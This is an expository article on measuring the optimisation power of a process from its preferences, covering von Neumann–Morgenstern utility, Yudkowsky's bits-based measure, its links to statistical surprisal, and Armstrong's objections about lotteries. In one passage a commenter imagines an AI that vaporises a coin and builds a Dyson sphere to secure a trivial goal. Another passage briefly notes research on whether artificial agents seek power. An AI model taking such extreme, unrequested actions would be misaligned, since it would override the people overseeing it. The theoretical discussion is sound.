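# Measuring how powerful an optimising process is from its preferences

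## Preference orderings, utility functions and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The process may be a person, a company, natural selection or a computer program. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) defines an optimisation process as one that selects some futures out of a space of possible futures by some criterion. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how choices should fit with beliefs and desires, and partly to agent foundations, a younger and smaller field whose members look for mathematical accounts of goals, agents and optimisation.

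Eliezer Yudkowsky made the original proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He began with the prediction that someone who thinks a mind is powerful, and knows something about its preferences, will expect the world to end up high in its preference ordering. The measurement problem is to reverse this inference and work out how powerful a process is, and in what units, from what it prefers and what it brought about. Some later writers hoped for a measure of optimisation analogous to Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is derived from probability distributions. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) asks whether such a measure could be derived from preference orderings or utility functions, and offers mostly negative evidence. The answer depends largely on how much information preferences contain, which decision theorists were debating long before anyone wrote about optimisation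 power.

### What an ordering contains

An outcome here is one complete way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the problem requires. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better using a single relation, "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets two conditions on that relation. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

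Both completeness and transitivity can be disputed. A reasonable person might be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, for instance. Many philosophers therefore hold that rationality does not require completeness, only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will trade it for B, then trade B for C, and then give up C plus a little money to get A back. She now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. The two conditions matter for a measure of power for a simpler reason. We can count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieved only if every outcome ranks above it, below it or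 level with it. Gaps or loops in the ordering leave that count undefined.

The word "prefers" is also somewhat ambiguous. Most philosophers, according to the encyclopedia, take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while an older tradition in economics identifies preference with the choice behaviour itself. Natural selection makes no judgements, so only something like the behavioural reading can apply to it. Yudkowsky assumes that the ordering is already known and asks what follows. How an observer could learn it is a separate and rather difficult question.

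A preference ordering over a finite set of outcomes can be represented by numbers, with larger numbers for better outcomes, exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. Decision theorists call this assignment of numbers an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. The textbook chapter *Preference* uses the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness works in the same way. Talc has hardness 1 and topaz has hardness 8, so topaz scratches talc, but this doesn't mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

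This freedom to choose any numbers that preserve the ordering becomes a problem when outcomes are uncertain, because average utilities depend on which numbers are chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry and unencumbered, then dry but encumbered, then wet. Suppose these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Unless the advice is arbitrary, the two sets of numbers must describe walkers who really differ, in a way that an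 ordering of outcomes cannot represent.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that utility was only ordinal, since choices between tea and coffee could never show that someone wants tea twice as much. Frank Ramsey found a way to measure strength of preference in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both methods use choices between lotteries as well as choices between sure things. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30 per cent chance of one thing and a 70 per cent chance of another. The risks a person would run to get an outcome show how much she wants it.

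Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what a preference ordering over lotteries must be like if it is to match a ranking by expected utility, that is, by the average utility of the prizes weighted by their probabilities. Their answer consists of four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: these comparisons contain no cycles.
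- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ordering, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, whatever the agent gets the rest of the time, provided that it is the same in both cases.

The theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is worth the same as the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

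Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people will deny that they would ever accept such a gamble, but the encyclopedia entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries that kind of risk.

Independence has met more serious resistance, most of it going back to a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In one version, a person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. She can take $2400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The same person then chooses between $2400 on 34 tickets and $2500 on 33 tickets, with nothing otherwise, and here many people choose the larger prize. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. If u is the utility of each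 prize, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2500) + 0.01 × u($0), once the 66 tickets that pay $2400 either way are removed. The second choice implies the reverse. Whether people who choose this way are irrational or the axiom is too strong is still disputed. Any measure of power that takes a utility function as its input therefore applies only to processes whose preferences over lotteries obey the axioms, and ordinary people's preferences do not always obey them.

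Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. They also proved that this function, called a vNM utility function, is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If u and u′ both represent the agent's preferences in this way, then u′ = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b. The transformation changes the unit (through a) and the zero (through b) but leaves the preferences the same. A vNM utility function is cardinal rather than ordinal because it contains information about the distances between outcomes.

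An agent does not necessarily have an expected-utility function inside it just because such a function can represent its preferences. Several philosophers have made this objection to arguments that move from "representable as" to "is", as the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility notes. In the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one commenter raises a related doubt, maintaining that optimisation itself requires only an ordering and that utilities become necessary only for an agent that must choose between actions with uncertain results. On this view, natural selection, which generates mutations and lets some of them die out, does not require any measure of how much better one state is than another. If that is right, a measure built on utilities would apply to agents rather than to optimisers in general.

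### What the numbers mean

Economists find a person's utilities with a procedure called a standard gamble. Suppose that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If it were 1/20, she would still rank the cities in the same order, but she would value Bangkok hardly more than Amsterdam.

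The procedure also works for outcomes outside the initial range. If Amsterdam stays at 0 and Cardiff at 1, she might prefer Dublin to both. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Amsterdam or Dublin, then half the utility of Dublin must equal 1, so Dublin has utility 2. The two starting values were arbitrary, but once they were chosen, her preferences determined the rest. Starting with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would have put Bangkok at 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

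Temperature is the standard comparison. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so a day that is "twice as hot" in Celsius is only 1.36 times as hot in Fahrenheit. The ratio changes because the two scales have different zeros. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees, so the ratio is still 2. Subtracting one reading from another removes the added constant b, and dividing one difference by another removes the scale factor a. Since vNM utilities permit the same changes of scale, ratios of utility differences are also preserved, while ratios of utilities are not. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that "only ratios of differences in utility are real" and treats any definition of optimisation power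 that depends on the choice of zero or unit as very questionable, because it would give two answers for the same agent.

An observer can convert one temperature scale into another by hanging two thermometers in the same room, but the utilities of two agents have no such common reference. Two travellers may agree on the ordering of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff and on the chance of 3/4, and could make all the same choices between lotteries, even if the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Without further assumptions, we therefore cannot say that ten units for one agent equal ten units for another, or that one of them has gained more. This is an old obstacle to adding up welfare across people. It is just as much of an obstacle to ranking processes by power, because the processes being compared may have quite different preferences.

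### Eight outcomes

Suppose there are eight outcomes, X0 to X7, and a process ranks them in that order from worst to best, with vNM utilities of 0 to 7. The equal spacing of the utilities doesn't follow from the ranking alone. It means that the process is indifferent between X3 for certain and a standard gamble with a 3/7 chance of X7 and a 4/7 chance of X0. The same holds for every other outcome Xk, with a k/7 chance of X7 and X0 otherwise.

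The example also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have if the process were absent or did nothing. Some authors call this the default distribution, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* lets it represent beliefs about what happens either without any action or under some default action. Here each outcome has a baseline probability of 1/8. The last two rows of the table apply positive affine transformations to the utilities, so they describe the same preferences.

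| | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Utility u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10u + 100 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| u − 7 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The most obvious measure of a process's power, the utility it achieved, depends on which row of utilities we use, so it doesn't describe the process itself. A process that brings about X6 scores 6 in the first row, 160 in the second and −1 in the third. Ratios between scores also depend on the row, so they don't describe the process either. The score for X6 is twice the score for X3 in the first row and about 1.23 times it in the second. In the third row, both scores are negative and the ratio is 1/4.

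A natural repair is to count the gain over what would have happened anyway. The average utility at baseline is 3.5, so X6 is a gain of 2.5. This gain no longer depends on the scale's zero, but it still depends on the unit, since on the scale 10u + 100 the same gain is 25. To remove the unit as well, we must divide by some other difference in utility. Dividing by the gap between the baseline average and the best outcome, which is 3.5, gives 5/7 on all three scales. But the theorem gives no reason to use this gap rather than the gap between X7 and X0, which would give 5/14, or the typical spread of the baseline. Choosing what to divide by takes a further argument, and much of the disagreement between utility-based proposals is about what that argument could be.

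Utility achieved also leaves out what would have happened without the process, and changing the scale would not fix this. If the baseline gives X6 a probability of 99 per cent, a process that "achieves" X6 may have done nothing. If the baseline instead gives X0 a probability of 99 per cent and some process brings about X3, the utility is only 3, but the result is hard to explain unless something influenced the outcome. An outcome's place in the ordering therefore does not by itself show how powerful the process was.

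Using only the preference ordering avoids questions about the zero and unit of utility, but it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. For example, the same ordering of X0 to X7 fits a process for which X6 is almost as good as X7, and also a process for which X6 is barely better than X0 and only X7 is worth having. Reaching X6 looks like a near-complete success for the first process and a near-complete failure for the second, but an ordinal measure must give both the same score if the baseline is the same.

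### Success and range

"Power" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them causes a lot of needless disagreement. It can mean success, which is how well a process does by its own preference ordering compared with what would have happened otherwise, or range, which is how many different goals a process or position could serve.

Success and range can differ widely, as an example with the eight outcomes shows. Suppose a machine produces X7 whenever someone switches it on and can do nothing else, while a panel has eight buttons, one for each outcome. For an owner who wants X7, the two are equally good, and any measure of success must score them alike when both deliver it. An owner who ranks X2 highest can get it only from the panel. The panel has the greater range because it can secure any of eight possible favourites, while the machine can secure only one.

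Many researchers mean range when they discuss whether agents will seek power. An interviewer on the podcast AXRP (2021) described Alexander Turner's work in this area as analysing agents through the range of goals they can achieve. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats power as something useful for a wide variety of final goals, and concludes that one cannot always rank options by power in this sense without substantive information about the goals. Measuring success instead requires one particular preference ordering and a baseline. This is the older question, and Yudkowsky began with it.

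Measures of success usually use bits, a unit of improbability. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits, so an event with probability 1/2 has one bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. This keeps the numbers manageable for very unlikely outcomes, since a one-in-a-million event has only about 20 bits. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so two independent events of three bits each together have six bits.

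Bits are useful here because they have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, which a vNM utility function lacks. Zero bits means certainty, each additional bit halves the probability, and this scale doesn't change when someone relabels the utilities. Yudkowsky's measure takes the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved and expresses it in bits, so it needs only a preference ranking of outcomes.

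## Yudkowsky's measure: counting the outcomes at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring optimisation power by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. He introduced the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle of any kind. Most of the working vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, nearly always gives a car without air conditioning. A few arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical, but the Corolla's designers still had to find one of the very few at least as good as it.

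### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the process's preference ordering.
2. Count the outcomes that rank level with or above the one the process achieved, including that outcome itself.
3. Divide this count by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

This is the counting version, and it treats all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of the process. The probability version replaces the share of outcomes with a baseline probability. If x is the outcome achieved and P is the baseline distribution, the optimisation power of x is

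OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

*Measuring Optimization Power* allows for both versions, since it requires only some measure of the space of outcomes and gives counting as the simplest. If the outcomes form a continuum, such as all the points where a ball could land, we can't count them and have to integrate over the measure instead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the baseline probability even for finite sets, because it assumes a baseline anyway.

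With the eight equally likely outcomes, the two versions agree:

| | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes at least as good | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseline probability of doing as well | 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Score in bits | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.42 | 2 | 3 |

A process scores 1 bit for bringing about X4, 2 for X6 and 3 for X7. Moving from X0 to X1 adds only 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight outcomes are still at least as good, but moving from X6 to X7 adds 1 bit, because the number of outcomes at least as good falls from two to one.

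The two versions differ when the baseline probabilities are unequal, as in the two cases described earlier. If X6 has a baseline probability of 99 per cent, a process that ends there still scores 2 bits by counting, but less than 0.015 bits by probability. If X0 has the 99 per cent and the other seven outcomes share the rest equally, a process that reaches X3 scores 0.68 bits by counting and about 7.1 bits by probability. Only the probability version puts these two processes in the right order, so "the score" will mean that version from here on. It depends on having the right baseline, which is often hard to specify.

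The score is at least 0 and at most minus the logarithm of the best outcome's baseline probability, which is 3 bits in the table. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) to power its search for evidence that the coin has really gone. This is strange if the score is supposed to cover everything the AI could do, but less strange if it measures success, since the goal had an even chance of being met anyway.

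### Relabelling the ranks

The formula uses only the relation "at least as good as", so changing the outcomes' utilities doesn't affect the score as long as their order stays the same. We can give the eight outcomes utilities of 0 to 7, or 100 to 170, or the cubes 0, 1, 8 and so on up to 343. In every case, only X6 and X7 are at least as good as X6, so X6 scores 2 bits. The measure therefore doesn't need a fixed zero and unit for utility, the lack of which made the utility achieved useless as a measure.

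The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require this much invariance. An agent with the cubed utilities would accept different gambles from an agent with the original utilities, but both would get the same scores.

Ties do affect the score, however. Another commenter described a puzzle with eight equally likely states, where the solver ranks x8 first, x7 second and the other six equal last. Reaching x8 scores 3 bits, reaching x7 scores 2, and reaching any of the other six scores 0. If the solver were also indifferent between x7 and x8, each would score 2 bits. A process that is indifferent between all outcomes always scores 0.

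The measure gives no score when preferences are cyclic. *Optimization* gives an example from evolutionary biology in which one version of a gene beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Yudkowsky concluded that we can't interpret such a system as optimising while it goes round the cycle.

### Surprise when no optimiser is present

Yudkowsky also described the score as how much a result would surprise someone who believed no optimisation process was present. X6 would be as surprising as two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and X7 as surprising as three heads in three tosses.

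Statisticians use the same formula for a different purpose. A p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, if a hypothesis and all the background assumptions are correct. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) recommends converting p-values into bits with −log₂ p, called the surprisal or S-value. The conventional threshold for a significant result, p = 0.05, is 4.3 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. Yudkowsky's score is an S-value in which the hypothesis is the baseline distribution and the test statistic is the outcome's rank. Much of what statisticians have learned about S-values therefore applies to optimisation power, and some of the mistakes they have made can be made there too.

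*On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) notes that surprise is a subjective human sensation, and that surprisal has no universal gradations of "high" and "low". Surprisal only compares a result with coin tosses. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) adds that surprisal in Shannon's sense is defined only in terms of probability within a specified model. A result that carries 20 bits of surprisal relative to one baseline may therefore be quite ordinary relative to another.

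In the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter disputed the surprise reading. They objected that the better we understand an optimiser, the less its results surprise us, so someone who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to deny that it optimises anything. The reply was that the score measures how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, whether or not we believe one is. Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room, and thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if she knew beforehand exactly what it would do. If she lowered that estimate to 1 in 4,096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

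The preference ranking must also be fixed independently of the result. Any particular sequence of thirty fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so anyone who sees the result and then ranks that sequence above all others can credit the tosses with 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky raised this problem, and inferring preferences legitimately is a separate one.

### The comparison with entropy

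Yudkowsky wrote that the measure calculates "the entropy of something". In information theory, entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution. For equally likely outcomes, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Yudkowsky suggested calling the improbability of doing at least as well a system's negentropy, or negative entropy, relative to a preference ordering.

He gave no formula for this, and a later reader asked what he had in mind. One formula that fits is the difference between two entropies. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. If we learn only that the outcome was X6 or better, two equally likely possibilities remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is 2 bits, which is the score of X6. For an unequal baseline we need the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OP(x) equals the KL divergence of the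 baseline restricted to outcomes at least as good as x from the full baseline.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch with two positions, one that saves the world and one that destroys it. Nobody knows which way the switch is set, so forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system cannot decrease, so that bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares where the photon goes, so the world has gained one bit of order relative to the preference ordering, even though its physical entropy has not fallen.

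This works only because preferences concern some features of the world and not others. According to Yudkowsky, if we cared about the waste heat as much as about the switch, the second law of thermodynamics would prevent us from ever optimising anything.

The score is closer to surprisal than to entropy, because it describes a single outcome, while entropy describes a whole distribution. A measure that resembled entropy would have to average scores over a distribution.

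### Two independent problems

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* listed among the attractions of Yudkowsky's measure that it adds across independent systems, as entropy does. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so hitting a one-in-four target in one problem and a one-in-eight target in another, independent problem is worth 5 bits. But measuring the two problems together requires a single preference ordering over pairs of outcomes, and the pairs that hit both targets are not always the same as the pairs at least as good as the one achieved.

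Suppose a process faces two problems, each with four equally likely outcomes to which it gives utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It achieves 2 in both, written (2,2). In each problem, two of the four outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Scored separately, each problem therefore gives 1 bit, and the scores sum to 2 bits.

The joint score depends on which of the sixteen pairs count as at least as good as (2,2). If a pair must be no worse in either problem, only (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3) qualify. That is a quarter of the pairs, so the joint score is 2 bits, as additivity predicts. But if the process ranks pairs by total utility, (1,3) and (3,1) also qualify, because a gain in one problem makes up for a loss in the other. Six of the sixteen pairs then qualify, and the joint score is only about 1.42 bits.

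| Joint outcome | Sum of separate scores | Joint score if no worse in both | Joint score if utilities add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2 bits | 2 bits (4 of 16) | 1.42 bits (6 of 16) |
| (3,0) | 2 bits | 2 bits (4 of 16) | 0.68 bits (10 of 16) |
| (3,3) | 4 bits | 4 bits (1 of 16) | 4 bits (1 of 16) |

The "no worse in both" rule preserves additivity but is not a complete ordering. For example, neither (2,2) nor (3,0) ranks above the other, since each is better in one problem. To get 2 bits for (2,2), we had to leave out of the count four pairs that rank neither above nor below it.

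The same difficulty arises for any process that has a complete ordering over both problems and always prefers to do better in one when the other stays the same. Every pair that is no worse in both problems is then at least as good overall, so the joint score is never more than the sum of the separate scores. The two are equal for every outcome only if no other pairs ever count as at least as good. The ordering would then be incomplete, because it could not rank two pairs that are each better in one problem. A complete ordering must therefore break additivity for at least one outcome. The scores still add for (3,3), because no trade-off between the problems can match that outcome.

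Statisticians made a similar mistake with S-values. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) corrected preprints of their own that had described S-values as additive over independent sources. The combined evidence against a hypothesis is less than the sum, because a given total can arise in many ways. By their method, two independent results of 1 bit each combine to only about 0.75 bits. Similarly, if we rank the sixteen pairs by the sum of their separate scores, eight pairs have a total of at least 2 bits, so the joint score of (2,2) is only 1 bit.

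### Expected scores, and the score for doing nothing

Adding scores is also awkward when one process works on the same kind of problem repeatedly. The commenter with the eight-state puzzle imagined a machine that always leaves the puzzle in its best state. It scores 3 bits per run, so two runs add up to 6 bits, although running twice surely doesn't make the machine stronger. The commenter proposed calling the total the optimisation pressure exerted, and reserving "optimisation power" for the expected score of a single run.

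*Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the expected score for actions in general. If pₐ(x) is the probability of outcome x when the agent takes action a, then

OP(a) = Σₓ pₐ(x) · OP(x).

Suppose a second machine leaves the puzzle in x7 with probability q and in x8 otherwise. Its expected score is 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q. If three runs happen to end in x7, x7 and x8, the average observed score is 7/3, or about 2.33 bits. But if q is really one in ten thousand, the expected score is almost 3 bits, and an observer who relied on those three runs would have underestimated the machine. (Whether an average of scores ranks lotteries sensibly is a further question.)

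If a process changes nothing, its outcomes follow the baseline distribution, so in the eight-outcome example each score in the first table has a probability of 1/8. The scores sum to about 8.70 bits, so this formula gives the process an expected score of about 1.09 bits. That is higher than the expected score of a process that reliably brings about X4.

This happens because scores are never negative, so bad luck can't cancel out the positive scores from good luck. An expected score is zero only when the process is certain to end in the worst outcome. With n equally likely outcomes, the expected score for doing nothing is log₂ n − (log₂ n!)/n. This is 0.5 bits for two outcomes and 1.40 for a hundred, and it approaches log₂ e, about 1.443 bits, as n grows. Greenland and Rafi give the same figure for the average S-value when the hypothesis under test is true, and call it the expected "noise"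 in the result.

Noise hardly matters for a single large score. At baseline, the probability of scoring at least s bits is at most 2⁻ˢ, so luck alone produces 20 bits at most about once in a million attempts. Noise matters more when scores are added together. In the eight-outcome example, a process that does nothing a thousand times has an expected total of about 1,088 bits.

We could subtract the baseline average. The statistician I. J. Good did essentially this in the 1950s, by taking 1 nat (1.443 bits) off each surprisal. Greenland and Rafi chose not to, because small surprisals then become negative, which makes little sense for an amount of evidence. Negative optimisation power is easier to accept, since a process can make things worse by its own preferences. After subtraction, X0 would score −1.09 bits and X4 about −0.09.

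A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a subtler correction, modelled on KL divergence. It takes an action's expected score against the baseline and subtracts the action's expected score with its own distribution as the baseline. Doing nothing then scores zero, as it should, but the correction creates a worse problem. A process that always produces X0 also scores zero, while one that produces X0 half the time and X1 the other half scores about 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 bits, although it never does worse than the first process and often does better. Subtracting a constant at least preserves the order in which Yudkowsky's measure ranks processes.

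### Why a small probability may not be evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky claimed that the surprise reading "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimised events are strong evidence for the optimisation processes that produce them. A commenter on the original post replied that this looked like the fallacy behind p-values.

Bayesian updating multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky's score instead uses a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at least as good as the one that happened, and calculates it only for the case where no optimiser is present. Suppose we know in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit result. Chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts, but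 an optimiser would never produce a 10-bit result, so the result is evidence against an optimiser.

The same thing can happen with the eight outcomes. Suppose an optimiser, if one is present, reaches X7 nine times in ten and X6 otherwise. X6 scores 2 bits, but its likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.125, or 0.8, so seeing it should make us slightly less confident that an optimiser is present. X7 has a ratio of 7.2, so seeing it should make us considerably more confident.

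The commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky's inference would work if an optimiser were as likely to exert any one number of bits as any other. For a continuous range of outcomes, suppose that an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and M bits. The likelihood ratio for a score of s bits is then 2ˢ/(M ln 2), so each extra bit doubles the odds that an optimiser is present. With M = 100, a 10-bit result multiplies those odds by about 15, much less than the factor of 1,024 one might infer from the tail probability, and any score below about 6.1 bits lowers them. The inference from high scores to optimisers can therefore be sound, but it depends on an assumption about how powerful optimisers tend to be, and the commenter was right that this assumption needs stating.

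Greenland and Rafi also cite a limit that does not require choosing M. For p below 1/e, and under strong restrictions on the rival hypotheses, the odds against the tested hypothesis can rise by a factor of at most 1/(−e·p·ln p). This limit is 2.46 for p = 0.05 and about 54 for a 10-bit score. The true factor may be far below 1, as in the 100-bit case.

*Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* interprets such bits more cautiously. An S-value measures information against a hypothesis together with its background assumptions, not support for any particular rival. A high optimisation score is likewise a reason to doubt the baseline, but the explanation may be a mistaken estimate of what would have happened anyway rather than an optimiser.

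Yudkowsky's best reply is probably to separate the strength of an optimiser from the evidence that one exists. Another participant in the 2023 discussion similarly compared the score to length, which measures how much of an object there is but does not define what an object is. The owner of the tidying robot already knows the robot is there, so she can say that it achieved 11 bits without a likelihood ratio. This reply gives up the claim that the score can be used directly in Bayesian updating, but it keeps the score as a measure of strength. If we expected any optimiser to reach 100 bits and observe only 10, we should first suspect that no optimiser was involved. If we later find that there was one, its score is still 10 bits, and we were wrong about how powerful it would be.

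## Uncertain outcomes: what an ordering cannot compare

Yudkowsky's measure scores a single outcome by taking the negative logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well. But few processes guarantee a single outcome. A treatment cures some patients and not others, and a chess program loses some of its games. To score such a process, we have to score a lottery over outcomes, and the obvious method is to take the expected score. In 2012, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong tested this method on the eight equally likely outcomes X0 to X7 and found that it failed.

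### Armstrong's test

Suppose one process always brings about X6, which scores 2 bits. Another brings about X4 half the time and X7 the other half. X4 scores 1 bit and X7 scores 3, so the second process averages 2 bits as well.

The gamble scores the plain average of 2 bits, because uncertainty alone cannot add to the score. Armstrong had considered a rule under which it would, based on Yudkowsky's comparison with entropy. The entropy of a mixture of two equally likely states includes an extra bit for not knowing which one we are in. With that bit the gamble would score 3, as much as X7 itself. But a process that reaches X7 only half the time, and does worse otherwise, can't be as powerful as one that always reaches it.

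He then changed the utilities without changing their order:

| Utilities of X4, X6 and X7 | Value of a sure X6 | Value of an even chance of X4 or X7 | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 bits |
| 4, 6, ten trillion | 6 | about five trillion | 2 bits |
| 4, ten trillion minus one, ten trillion | ten trillion minus one | about five trillion | 2 bits |

The gamble is far better than X6 in the second row and far worse in the third, but their scores are equal in every row. If X4 and X6 keep their original utilities, the tie is correct only when X7's utility is exactly 8.

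Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found a smaller example in 2023, in which the process that does better by its own preferences gets the lower average score. There are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One process always produces the middle outcome, and the other produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2. But it scores only −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, while the second scores either 0 or 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79.

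One commenter replied to Armstrong that he was mixing preferences with utilities, and that there could be two kinds of optimisation power, one for each. The suggestion is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the average. Averaging 1 and 3 to get 2 assumes that the step from X4 to X6 counts for as much as the step from X6 to X7, which the ordering doesn't establish.

### Counting lotteries as outcomes

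Armstrong worried that his test might be unfair. X6 scores 2 bits when the only alternatives are the eight outcomes, but the alternatives could include every lottery over them. Each lottery is a list of eight probabilities that sum to one. The set of all such lists is called a simplex, and its eight corners are the sure outcomes. We could rank the lotteries by expected utility, put a uniform measure on the simplex, and score each lottery by the share of lotteries that are at least as good.

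This works better than the average in that it puts the scores in the right order, and they would change if the utilities did. With utilities of 0 to 7, only one lottery in 5,040 is at least as good as a sure X6, which scores 12.3 bits. About one in 296 is at least as good as the even chance of X4 or X7, which scores 8.2 bits. But the scheme needs the utilities to rank the lotteries, so it no longer uses only an ordering of outcomes.

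It also gives X7 an infinite score. No other lottery is as good as a sure X7, and a single point has no volume in the simplex, so the share is zero. Lotteries close to X7 have finite scores, but these rise without limit as the chance of X7 approaches one. If we wanted a lottery's score to be the average of its outcomes' scores, a lottery that gives X7 with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and X0 otherwise would have to score higher than a sure X6. Armstrong concluded that no averaging rule could work, and that anyone using the measure must list all possible outcomes in advance, including the uncertain ones. He was uneasy about this because a Bayesian treats a lottery as uncertainty about which outcome will occur, not as another outcome.

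The infinite score is perhaps the smaller problem, since a commenter pointed out that nobody ever achieves the absolute certainty needed to earn it. The larger problem is that the numbers no longer measure improbability. The baseline is a single lottery, the one at the centre of the simplex. It brings about X6 or X7 a quarter of the time, and nothing in it happens only once in 5,040 attempts. Another commenter noted that a process that can produce either X1 or X2 may be unable to produce an even mixture of the two, so most of the simplex may consist of options that no process has.

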